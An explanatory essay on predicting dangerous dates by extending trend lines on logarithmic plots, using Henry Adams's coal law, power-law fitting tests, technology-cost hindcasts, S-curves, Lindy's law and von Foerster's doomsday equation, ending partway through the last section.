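# Predicting sudden technological danger by extending trend lines on logarithmic plots

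## Logarithmic plots and the argument from a straight line to a dangerous date

A logarithmic plot is a chart where equal distances along at least one axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by a steady percentage makes a straight line when it is plotted on a logarithmic axis against time on an ordinary axis, and a straight line is easy to extend past the last data point. For more than a century, people have extended such lines to predict when something dangerous would happen, such as the arrival of a weapon, a social breakdown or the creation of a machine more capable than its builders.

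The American historian Henry Adams made an early argument of this kind in 1904, in *A Law of Acceleration*, a late chapter of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*. Adams set out his reasoning openly, so it can be checked against the century of data that has come in since. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count him among the forerunners of the "singularity", the idea that ever faster technical progress leads to a point after which human affairs cannot continue as we know them.

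### Adams's coal curve

Adams wanted one number for the progress of society, and he picked coal. The power that the world got from its coal, he wrote, had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He meant useful power rather than tonnage: by his estimate engines had improved so much over those sixty years that each ton did three to four times the work. As a check he took the ocean steamer. A passenger of 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. (It is a loose check. Adams gave no measured figure for a steamer of 1835 to set beside his 234.)

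Adams then applied the ratio to things he had no figures for. He could find no growth rate for the intensity of heat, so he used the one for coal. He was living in Paris, where he claimed he could not stand near an official without calculating the chances of an explosion. He applied the ratio to bombs too, and reckoned that they would double in force and number every ten years as long as the rates of progress held. He predicted that by 2000 every American would know how to control unlimited power, and that well before then, if the acceleration lasted one more generation, society would need "a new social mind".

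Six doublings between 1840 and 1900 multiply a quantity by 64. Ten more doublings by 2000 multiply it again by 1,024.

Adams's estimate of past growth was about right. According to Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*, the world burned coal equivalent to 28 million tonnes of oil in 1840 and 480 million in 1900, a 17-fold rise. Multiplying this by Adams's factor of three or four for better engines gives a 51- to 69-fold rise, a range that includes his figure of 64.

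Over the next hundred years, however, coal grew only 4.4 times, from 480 to 2,116 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2000. Primary energy, meaning the energy in all fuels and other sources before conversion, grew about 8.5 times, from 1,092 to 9,242 million tonnes. That is about three doublings, while Adams's law predicted ten.

Adams was counting useful power, so improvements in engine efficiency count too. J. Storrs Hall, who named the old trend the "Henry Adams Curve" in *Running on Empty* (2021), puts the growth of energy efficiency at 2% a year. Over a century that compounds to a factor of about seven, which would raise the growth in useful power to a factor of roughly 61, still only a seventeenth of 1,024.

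The law failed so badly after fitting so well partly because two of the three factors behind the 64-fold rise had upper limits. In 1840 most of the world's energy came from wood and other biomass, and coal supplied about 6.5%. By 1900 coal supplied 44%. Over that period total energy use grew about 2.5 times, coal's share of it grew nearly seven times, and engines became three or four times more efficient. Coal's share cannot exceed 100%, and an engine cannot deliver more energy than its fuel contains. Only total energy use, which grew the least, had no such limit. Nobody can see this from the line, because it shows only the product of the three factors.

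The forecast also depends on which quantity is plotted. Adams's forecast would have been much more accurate if he had followed electricity instead of coal. Visualizing Energy's *World electricity generation since 1900* gives 66.4 terawatt-hours for 1900 and 29,165 for 2022, a 439-fold rise and nearly nine doublings. Doubling every ten years would have produced a rise of about 4,700-fold. But a forecaster in 1904 had no obvious reason to prefer the electricity line to the coal line, and the two give very different forecasts for the century that followed.

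### The four premises

Adams's chapter contains no chart, but a quantity that doubles every ten years forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot. His argument has the same four premises as later arguments that include a chart.

1. **The data follow the line.** Coal power really did double about every ten years from 1840 to 1900.
2. **The line will continue.** A law of acceleration, Adams wrote, "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man".
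3. **A known level of the quantity marks the danger.** For Adams this was the level that one more generation of doubling would bring.
4. **The danger is sudden at that level.** He compared thought to salt in solution, which must at some point "enter a new phase subject to new laws". The mind "would need to jump".

The predicted date is when the extended line crosses the danger threshold in premise 3. The date is meaningful only if all four premises are true, and they need different kinds of evidence. Sixty years of coal statistics support the claim that coal power followed the line, and give some support to the claim that it would continue to. They contain no evidence about how much power a society can handle, or whether it fails gradually or all at once.

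Adams had reasons besides the line itself to expect it to continue. *Is energy the god of progress?*, in Engelsberg Ideas, reports that before 1893 he had projected the horsepower of steamers forward and assumed that growth would reach a limit as coal ran short. Then he saw the dynamos at the Chicago World's Fair and began to anticipate nearly free energy within a generation. Radium, whose output seemed inexhaustible, convinced him. He also knew that the sceptics had a poor record. Fifty years earlier, he noted, scientists had taken for granted that the acceleration could not last, and two generations, John Stuart Mill among them, had predicted a stationary period that had not come. Anyone who bet against the coal trend between 1850 and 1900 would have lost.

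He also named the alternative, writing that the human mind must reach its limits of growth if it behaved "like a vegetable". He had no way of telling which case applied.

Defenders of a trend often answer the claim that growth has limits by pointing to successor technologies. Fisher and Severini report the inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of this argument, in which each technology levels off but the next one takes over and grows more steeply, so the total stays exponential. Energy is a fair test because coal's successors did arrive. According to Encyclopédie de l'énergie, coal grew by only 1.2% a year between 1913 and 2000, while oil and gas grew by more than 5% and primary electricity (hydraulic and nuclear) by more than 7%. The total still fell far below the old coal trend line, because the newer sources grew fast from a small base and had also slowed down by the time they were large.

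Hall disagrees about what the break means. By his account, usable energy had grown by about 7% a year for some three centuries: 3% from population, 2% from efficiency and 2% from energy use per person. American energy use per person grew by 2% a year until the 1970s and then levelled off. He argues that continued growth "should have been quite technologically feasible", which would make the break a matter of choice rather than a physical limit. He may be right about the United States after 1970, but the law still fails for the world as a whole. World energy consumption grew by 1.7% a year from 1800 to 2000, and adding Hall's 2% for efficiency brings that to a little under 4%, far below 7%. It also makes little difference to someone who needs a date whether physics or politics caused the break.

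The threshold is the weakest part of Adams's case. One generation is about three doublings, or eight times the power of 1900. The world passed that level somewhere between the 1950s and the 1990s, depending on how much of the gain in engine efficiency is counted, and no jump in the human mind accompanied it. The coal curve did not predict the atomic bomb of 1945, the sudden danger that did arrive.

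### Semi-log and log-log plots

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal additions, so 0 to 2,500 takes up as much room as 2,500 to 5,000. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications. A semi-log plot has one logarithmic axis, normally the vertical one, and one ordinary axis, usually showing time. A log-log plot has two logarithmic axes. Four kinds of growth recur in arguments about dangerous dates, and they look different on each kind of plot.

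*Exponential growth* is growth by the same factor in every equal period. A quantity that grows at a rate r per year has a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, so at 7% a year it doubles in about 10.2 years, which is Adams's law. If y = C·gᵗ, then log y = log C + t·log g. This equation is linear in t, so exponential growth is a straight line on a semi-log plot.

A *power law* is a relation y = C·xᵃ. Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. For example, if the exponent a is 2, doubling x quadruples y. Taking logarithms gives log y = log C + a·log x, which is a straight line with slope a on a log-log plot.

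*Hyperbolic growth* has the form y = C/(t₀ − t), so y becomes infinite at a finite date, t₀. Exponential growth can become enormous, but it remains finite on every date. In his later "Rule of Phase", Adams switched to a curve that goes to infinity, and other writers have fitted one to world population.

An *S-curve*, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential and levels off at a limit.

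In the table below, the exponential is 2ᵗ, the power law is t², the hyperbola is 72/(9 − t), and the S-curve has a limit of 100.

| t | Exponential | Power law | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 24 | 39.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 64 | 72 | 71.9 |
| 9 | 512 | 81 | infinite | 83.7 |

The exponential quadruples each time t increases by 2, while the power law quadruples each time t doubles. At t = 4, all four curves are between 13.8 and 16. At t = 9, one is infinite and another is approaching its upper limit.

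| | Ordinary axes | Semi-log | Log-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | steepening curve | straight line | curve that bends upward |
| Power law (exponent above 1) | steepening curve | rising curve that flattens | straight line, slope equal to the exponent |
| Hyperbolic | slow rise, then vertical at t₀ | bends upward, vertical at t₀ | bends upward, vertical at t₀; straight only against the time left, t₀ − t |
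| S-curve | an S | straight at first, then flat | bends upward, then flattens |

People often call any chart with a logarithmic axis a "log-log plot", but many of these charts are semi-log, with years evenly spaced along the bottom. The difference matters because extending a straight line gives very different answers on the two kinds of plot. On either kind, a straight line can be drawn exactly through Adams's two end points, 1 in 1840 and 64 in 1900. Extended to 2000, the line on a semi-log plot reaches 1,024 times the 1900 level. On a log-log plot with time counted from 1800, it reaches about 23 times that level. If time is counted from 1700 instead, it reaches about 113 times, because a logarithmic time axis needs a year zero and the choice of that year changes the slope.

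### Why the line persuades

Adams wrote at the start of his chapter that "images are not arguments", though he went on to use several. Twenty years later, the statistician R. A. Fisher wrote more bluntly in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) that "diagrams prove nothing". He explained that they bring out features of the data and suggest tests, but cannot replace those tests.

This warning applies more to logarithmic plots than to most others, because they make errors look smaller. On a chart 10 centimetres tall that runs from 1 to 100,000, enough for Adams's law from 1840 to 2000, each factor of ten takes up 2 centimetres. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses by 6 millimetres, and a data point 2 millimetres across covers a range of about 26%. Even after the generous allowance for efficiency, Adams's forecast for 2000 misses by about 2.5 centimetres. On a linear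 axis of the same height, the forecast would be 6.6 centimetres up and the outcome 0.4 centimetres up.

A straight line also looks more like a scientific law than a curve does. But the person who draws the chart chooses the axes, and when there are only a few points, one of the several kinds of axis will usually make them fall fairly close to a straight line.

Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic tested how people read logarithmic charts. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, showed people the same death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. According to the results quoted in Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020), 84% of the linear group correctly answered a basic question about which week had more deaths, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The two groups also differed in how worried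 they were and which policies they preferred. The effect on policy views is less certain than the effect on reading, because another team reported the opposite in a paper titled *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* for confinement.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), tested how well people read charts separately from how well they predict with them. They showed 95 Lithuanian students invented case counts for three countries. One value was 300, which lay halfway between the gridlines for 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic chart. 86% of the students read this value correctly with ordinary axes, and 42% did with logarithmic axes. Many of those who misread the logarithmic chart answered 500, as if the scale were ordinary. Computer science students were more confident than language students but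 no more accurate.

When the students had to predict which of two countries a third would follow, 96% of those with logarithmic axes chose correctly, compared with 60% of those with ordinary axes. When they had to estimate a number for day 10, those with ordinary axes guessed too low and those with logarithmic axes guessed too high. So logarithmic plots, which show exponential growth most clearly, may also lead people to overestimate future values.

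Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found a similar benefit from logarithmic axes in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. Their 122 volunteers saw twenty days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the cases on day 30. Estimates from logarithmic plots were much more accurate overall, and close to the target when growth averaged 31% a day. In both experiments, however, the researchers had decided in advance how the growth would continue, so they tested only how well volunteers could extend a line. Changing the axis cannot settle whether extending a real trend is justified.

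### What the plots are good for

Ordinary axes also mislead, so these problems are no reason to go back to them. In a 1914 textbook on charts, excerpted by croton.news, Willard Brinton warned that the slope of a curve on ordinary axes "tells nothing about the percentage rate of growth". A curve can get steeper every year while the growth rate stays the same or falls.

R. A. Fisher advised choosing axes on which the law in question would be a straight line, so that departures from it would stand out. His example was a baby's weight, which rose by about 1.66 ounces a day and formed a nearly straight line on ordinary axes. When the weight was plotted as a logarithm, the line flattened after the first week, because 1.66 ounces was a shrinking percentage of the baby's weight. The logarithmic plot made it clear that the baby was not growing exponentially.

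Coal consumption grew by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.8 in every decade from the 1840s to the 1890s, and the 1890s, at 1.55, were on the slow side. On ordinary axes, however, consumption seems to take off in the 1890s, because that decade added 171 million tonnes of oil equivalent to the annual total, more than the whole world had burned in 1870. Someone looking at that plot could easily conclude that something new had happened, but the take-off disappears on a semi-log plot.

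Coal tonnage grew by a factor of 1.52 in the decade after 1900, so a reader who checked it in 1910 would have found that it still followed the line and that Adams seemed to be right. Over the next decade the factor was 0.97, meaning that tonnage fell slightly.

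## Testing a fitted line and measuring how quickly its forecasts go wrong

Adams's first two premises are that the data follow the line and that the line will continue. A statistician can test the first by checking whether another curve fits the data as well as the straight line does, and the second by measuring how far off earlier extrapolations of the same kind were.

### Straightness as evidence

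The most careful work on straight lines in log-log plots uses them for a slightly different purpose, to describe how common cases of different sizes are. There are a few huge earthquakes, wars and cities, and a great many small ones. If the frequency of cases of size x is proportional to x^−α, the sizes follow a power-law distribution, and the log-log plot of frequency against size is a straight line with slope −α. Researchers commonly plot the data, see a roughly straight line, and read the exponent α off its slope. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that this "can be grossly erroneous", and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a three-step procedure to replace it.

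They begin by estimating the curve. Real data rarely follow a power law all the way down, so the analyst has to choose a minimum size, x_min, and ignore everything below it. Clauset and colleagues choose the x_min at which the data and the fitted curve agree best, judged by the largest gap between their cumulative curves (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance). For the exponent they take the value that makes the observed data most probable:

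α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

Here n is the number of observations at or above x_min, and the standard error is about (α − 1)/√n. To compare their formula with line-fitting, they generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The formula gave 2.50. Fitting a straight line to a histogram with logarithmic bins gave 1.19, with a stated error of only 0.02. With an exponent of 2.5, a value ten times as large is about 316 times as rare, but with 1.19 it is only about 15 times as rare. Someone who trusted the line would therefore expect far too many extreme events.

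An analyst can fit a power law to any dataset, so the next step is a goodness-of-fit test. A computer draws a few thousand artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and records how far each dataset strays from its own fit. The p-value is the fraction of artificial datasets that stray further than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

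Even if a power law passes the earlier tests, another curve may fit the data at least as well. The last step compares how probable the data are under the power law and under alternatives such as the exponential, the log-normal (in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve) and a power law with a cut-off, which bends downward at the largest sizes. Clauset and colleagues favor one curve only if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

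Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 datasets that people had conjectured to follow power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test, and seven failed it, including earthquakes, forest fires and the fortunes of the richest Americans. After also comparing the power law with rival curves, they rated the support for it as "good" only for the frequencies of words in *Moby-Dick*. Solar flares had a p-value of 1.00, the highest possible, but the curve with a cut-off clearly fitted them better.

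The data set closest to this subject covers 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population. A power law passed the test, but a log-normal distribution was also plausible. The two curves differ little over the range of wars already fought, but they can give very different probabilities for a war larger than any on record, which is the kind people most want to know about.

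Small samples make it harder to tell a power law from other distributions. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 numbers each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, and all three sets looked roughly straight on log-log axes. At that sample size, their test usually could not reject the power law for any of the three.

### What carries over to trends in time

The formula for α and the comparison with artificial samples apply to distributions, such as those of the flares and wars, which are treated as independent observations whose order does not matter. They do not transfer to a trend such as coal tonnage by year, which has one value per year, each starting from the previous year's level. Running Adams's coal figures through that software would therefore not test his trend.

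The general warnings still apply to trend lines. Looking straight on the plot is necessary but not sufficient to show that data follow the law. Other curves need to be tested too, and they may diverge from the line only beyond the range of the data. Choosing x_min is like choosing the year in which a trend line starts, which forecasters often do after looking at where the data become straight.

A close fit is weak evidence in both settings. For example, the power law t² is a curve on semi-log axes, but a straight line fitted to it from t = 10 to t = 20 still accounts for 99% of the variation in the logarithm. This is because t² only quadruples over that range, and a short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. By t = 40, the fitted line is four times too high. This mistake is less likely with a trend that covers several factors of ten, although Clauset and colleagues note that a log-normal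 can pass for a power law over many orders of magnitude.

The errors in yearly data also come in runs. If coal tonnage is above the line this year, it will probably be above it next year too. When the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.8, thirty yearly errors carry about as much information about an average as three or four independent ones. The usual formulas treat all thirty as independent, so they give error bars that are much too narrow. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) met a related problem in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* when they fitted the costs of 51 products and technologies against cumulative production. In about half the cases, a standard diagnostic indicated that the close fit might be spurious, since two unrelated quantities can fit closely simply because both drift steadily.

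Many plots of technical progress show record-setters only, such as the fastest vehicle or the best machine so far. A record cannot fall, so the line has to go up or stay flat. It can also rise steadily when nothing underneath is improving. Suppose every attempt draws its result from the same unchanging distribution, with a 1/x chance of scoring at least x. The median record is about 15 after 10 attempts, 145 after 100 and 1,440 after 1,000, which is very nearly a straight line on log-log axes. If the number of attempts doubles every year, the typical record roughly doubles every year as well, and a semi-log plot shows what looks like exponential progress. (Real attempts do usually improve. The plot of records just cannot separate improvement from the growing number of tries.)

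### How well extrapolation has done

Forecasters can't yet check whether a fitted line will continue, but they can test their methods on past data. In hindcasting, they make a forecast using only the data available by some earlier year, then compare it with what happened.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well six proposed laws predicted the costs of 62 technologies. The six included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, in which cost falls as a power law of the total number of units produced so far. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law did nearly as well. They concluded that technological progress is forecastable, and that the square root of the logarithmic error grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast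 looks, typically by 2.5% a year.

Lafond and colleagues explain the near-tie. If cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law, like Moore's law, predicts that cost falls exponentially with time, so past data cannot be used to tell the two laws apart. Their predictions differ once production stops growing. Suppose cost falls by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production has been doubling every two years. If annual output then stays flat, the next three doublings take about 3.4, 6.8 and 13.7 years. Wright's law predicts a 20% fall in cost over each of those periods, while Moore's law predicts a 20% fall every two years. The forecast from the same straight line on a semi-log plot therefore depends on what the forecaster thinks is driving the decline.

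In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how large the errors of a simple extrapolation should be. They started with 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and polyester fibre, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they took every run of six consecutive years, estimated the average yearly change, and projected it forward as far as the data allowed. This gave 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

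Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Fitting an ordinary trend line assumes that a bad year leaves no trace and the next value returns to the line. In a random walk the shock stays, and every later value starts from the new level. The forecast therefore begins at the latest data point, and the estimate of the drift is just the total change over the past m years divided by m.

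The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks accumulate, and after τ years their total has a variance of K²τ. The drift is also only an estimate, with a variance of K²/m, and because the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, this adds K²τ²/m. The variance of the forecast error is the sum:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

For short horizons the shocks matter most. At τ = m, when the forecast reaches as far forward as the data reach back, the two sources are equal. Beyond that the error comes mostly from not knowing the true slope. (When K also has to be estimated from the data, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is close to 1 unless m is small.)

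In the hindcasts, errors grew with the horizon in about the way this formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large. Farmer and Lafond traced this to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next. If a fraction θ of each year's shock reappears in the following year's change, the variance becomes

K² / (1 + θ²) × [ −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) ]

A single value, θ = 0.63, matched the errors at nearly all twenty horizons. The match is less impressive because 0.63 was chosen to produce it, and estimates from the individual technologies average about 0.25, but it is still notable that one value fits so many horizons. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. At longer horizons, there was some evidence that progress was a little slower than the line predicted.

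This is the best evidence that extending a line can work, but it has limits. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies with hindsight. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which to leave out. They also tested only unit costs. Their exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential, and their data did not include quantities such as explosive yield or speed.

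### From an error in level to an error in date

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules. The modules' price had a drift of −0.10 (a fall of about 10% a year), K was 0.15, m was 33, and the 2013 price was $0.82 per watt. The table gives forecasts for two horizons. Each range extends one standard deviation either side of the forecast, so the outcome should fall inside it about two times in three.

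| | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast, per watt | $0.50 | $0.11 |
| Standard deviation of log price | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| The same as a factor | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Range of prices | $0.35 to $0.71 | $0.05 to $0.26 |
| Factor with θ = 0.63 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Anyone who predicts a dangerous date needs to know the error in years, which is approximately the error in the logarithm divided by the annual drift. For a forecast 20 years ahead, this is 0.85/0.10, or 8.5 years either way, and for one 5 years ahead it is 3.6 years either way.

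The true range of arrival times extends further on the late side than the early side, because shocks keep accumulating during a delay. The price is forecast to reach $0.11 in 20 years. The lower edge of the one-standard-deviation band reaches that price after about 13 years and the upper edge after about 32. With correlated shocks, the range widens to 12 to 39 years, and for the five-year forecast of $0.50 it is about 2 to 14 years.

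Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies are also noisier, which reduces the advantage of a steep line. The error in a forecast date depends on K divided by the size of the drift. That ratio is 1.5 for solar modules and about 0.5 for transistors, whose price fell fast, with a drift of −0.50. For transistors, the first approximation of the error in a date forecast 20 years ahead is under three years either way. Some lines can therefore date a level fairly well, and the forecaster can work out which ones from the yearly changes before making the prediction.

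All of this assumes that the drift stays the same. Adams's coal example shows what can happen when it changes. Had coal tonnage kept growing at its pre-1900 rate, it would have multiplied by about 114 by 2000. Growth had varied so little from decade to decade that K was at most about 0.1 per decade. With six decades of data and a horizon of ten, the simple formula then gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, or a factor of 1.7. Tonnage actually rose 4.4-fold, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of 26, or more than six standard deviations. The error bars were based on sixty unusually smooth years, which gave no indication of how the slope might change.

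### When an S-curve starts to show

The standard objection to any exponential forecast is that the curve will turn out to be an S-curve, but the two are almost identical until late. An S-curve with limit L grows at the rate r(1 − y/L), where y is its current value and r is its starting rate. It is about 1% below the exponential it began as when y is 1% of L, and about 10% below when y is 10% of L.

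Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year at first. It may have no limit, a limit of 100,000 or a limit of 10,000.

| Year | No limit | Limit 100,000 | Limit 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 7,662 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 91,294 | 9,906 |

After ten years of data, the largest gap is 9%. If the series is as noisy as solar prices, where a typical year's change differs from the average by about 15%, no test will reliably detect that gap. Ten years later, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100.

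Fitting an S-curve to the early data does not solve this problem. The estimated limit is roughly the current value divided by the fraction by which it falls short of the exponential. At a value of 1,000, a shortfall of 10% implies a limit of 10,000, and a shortfall of 1% implies 100,000. A small measurement error can therefore change the estimated limit by a factor of ten, or hide the shortfall so that the fit shows no limit. The slowdown is clear by the time the quantity reaches half its limit, because the growth rate has halved, but by then less than one doubling remains.

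A limit known from elsewhere, such as the ceiling on coal's share of world energy, is much more useful than a bend in the data.

### Levelling-off that did not come

The same ambiguity misleads people who predict a slowdown. Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten into an S-curve too early. Its main example outside AI is solar power. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra compares the actual growth of solar deployment with successive forecasts from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. According to Alexander, each edition predicted that deployment would soon level out, but it kept growing every year. He finds the same pattern in the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow, while it continued at the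 same pace. He also includes S-curves that a Wharton team fitted to the lengths of tasks AI models can do.

The forecasters were right that a slowdown was bound to come in all these cases. But they also forecast when it would come, with no better evidence for their dates than the people extending the line had for theirs. Someone who predicts a slowdown every year will eventually be right, even without knowing when it will happen.

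Farmer and Lafond give figures for one such disagreement, over solar energy. From 1983 to 2013 the world's solar energy grew by 42.5% a year, while total energy use had been growing by 2.6% a year. Solar supplied about 0.22% of the total in 2014. If both trends held, it would reach 20% in 13.7 years, or 2027. The International Energy Agency's "high renewables" scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity by 2050, a figure recently raised from 11%. Electricity accounts for about 40% of primary energy, so in that scenario solar would supply only about 6% of primary energy, more than twenty years after the trend would have taken it to 20%.

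In late 2026, solar supplies far less than a fifth of the world's energy, so the straight-line extrapolation has not proved accurate either. Farmer and Lafond offered the calculation for perspective, without error bars, and pointed to cases where extrapolation works poorly. Wind power's growth changed slope sharply around 1988, and extending nuclear output from 1980 would have produced a forecast far more optimistic than anyone would make today. Experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were also too low, by a factor of about three for several decades.

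### The Lindy rule

Alexander advises forecasters to work out what drives the trend and where it must stop, as an engineer might for airspeed records. If they can't, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which says that a process will go on for about as long as it already has. He says most people date the present era of scaling up AI models from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. He concludes that it should last about another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

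The essay does not derive the 22% in full, but it is easy to do. Suppose a trend will last T years in all and the forecaster comes across it at a random moment, knowing nothing about how long such trends last. The fraction of its life already past is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend of age a will last at least b more years only if that fraction is at most a/(a + b), so

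P(at least b more years) = a/(a + b)

With a = 7 and b = 2, this is 7/9. The chance that the trend ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%. Setting the probability to one half gives b = a, so the trend's median remaining life equals its current age.

That is a statement about the median. Alexander also writes that the trend will continue "on average" for another seven years, but under this formula the average remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last so long that the average keeps growing as more trends are counted. For the average to be seven years, lifetimes must follow a steeper power law, in which the chance of lasting at least b more years is (a/(a + b))². The chance of an end within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. The argument for the rule gives no basis for choosing between the two formulas.

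The starting date matters as much. Alexander mentions that AI had been improving dramatically since at least GPT-1, an early language model that he dates to 2017. Counting from then makes the trend nine years old and lowers the 22% to 18%. His own version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, so a forecaster who thinks it changed two years ago gets 50%. The rule counts any change of shape as an end, so the 22% covers sudden accelerations as well as slowdowns.

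People plot a quantity once it has become impressive and publish warnings once the line seems close to a dangerous level, so they don't come across trends at random moments. The rule therefore has no basis for assuming that the elapsed fraction of a trend's lifetime is uniformly distributed, though it is hard to say which way this biases the results.

Lindy's law is meant for people who know almost nothing else. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies it to how long an alien civilisation's technology might remain detectable, a question on which there are no data, and cites an argument by Ord that the law can be a useful guide when information on lifespans is scarce. A forecaster of solar prices has a record of past prices to use, and so does not need Lindy's law. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts of technology costs improved as they used longer stretches of past data,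 up to 16 years, about as expected if each technology's drift stays constant.

In 1904 Adams's coal trend was 64 years old, counting from 1840. The rule would have given it an even chance of lasting until 1968 and a 20% chance of ending by 1920. The trend did end by 1920, but one such outcome does not refute the rule. Still, coal's already large share of world energy was a better reason than the trend's age to doubt the next six doublings.

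## Log-log plots against time and the dates at which they reach infinity

A forecaster who extends an exponential has to choose which level of the quantity counts as dangerous, because no point on the curve is special. Hyperbolic growth seems to make that choice unnecessary. Its formula is y = C/(t₀ − t), where the constant t₀ is the date at which y reaches infinity, so anyone who fits the curve to data also gets a date.

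Taking logarithms gives log y = log C − log(t₀ − t), so the hyperbola is a straight line with slope −1 when both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows the time left until t₀. Equally spaced points on that axis mark 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years left, and the quantity grows tenfold from each point to the next. The date t₀ itself cannot be plotted, because zero has no logarithm.

Two of Adams's four premises now seem to need no separate support. The exact danger threshold hardly matters, because the curve reaches all the very high levels just before t₀, which also makes the danger sudden. The argument then depends entirely on the first two premises, which are that the data follow this curve and no other, and that they will keep following it at growth rates nobody has ever seen.

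### Adams's square roots

Adams tried a curve of this type in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last about 17 and a half years, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would follow and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

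Adams's date for the limit depends on his unit of time, because he calculated it by taking square roots. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, the square root of 3,600 is 60, and 60 months is five years. Counted in months, the limit falls in 1905, four years before he wrote the essay.

Shrinking each phase by a fixed fraction would have avoided this, since half of 300 years is the same length of time as half of 3,600 months. The phases would still run out at a definite date, because 300 + 150 + 75 and so on never adds up to more than 600 years. Infinitely many phases can therefore fit into a finite time, and all the later forecasts of this kind rely on a sum like this.

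### Von Foerster's equation

The most famous of these plots appeared in *Doomsday* (1960), by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Mora and Amiot. Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-curve. *Doomsday* argued that people might be an exception because they communicate. On this argument, creatures that cannot communicate play something close to a zero-sum game, while people form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population becomes a single player with nature as its opponent. Extra people then strengthen the coalition and improve living conditions, so the growth rate should rise with the population.

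Let N be the population and a its growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. Then dN/dt = aN, which is exponential growth if a is constant. Von Foerster and colleagues instead made a rise slowly with N, as a₀N^(1/k), which gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

and the solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

K combines the other constants. With k = 1, this is the plain hyperbola. Each doubling of the population then takes half of the time left before t₀, so the first three doublings take a half, a quarter and an eighth of the time left at the start, and infinitely many doublings fit before t₀.

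To test the idea, they searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, reaching from the time of Christ almost to 1958. They checked that the estimates did not merely copy one another and fitted the curve by least squares:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

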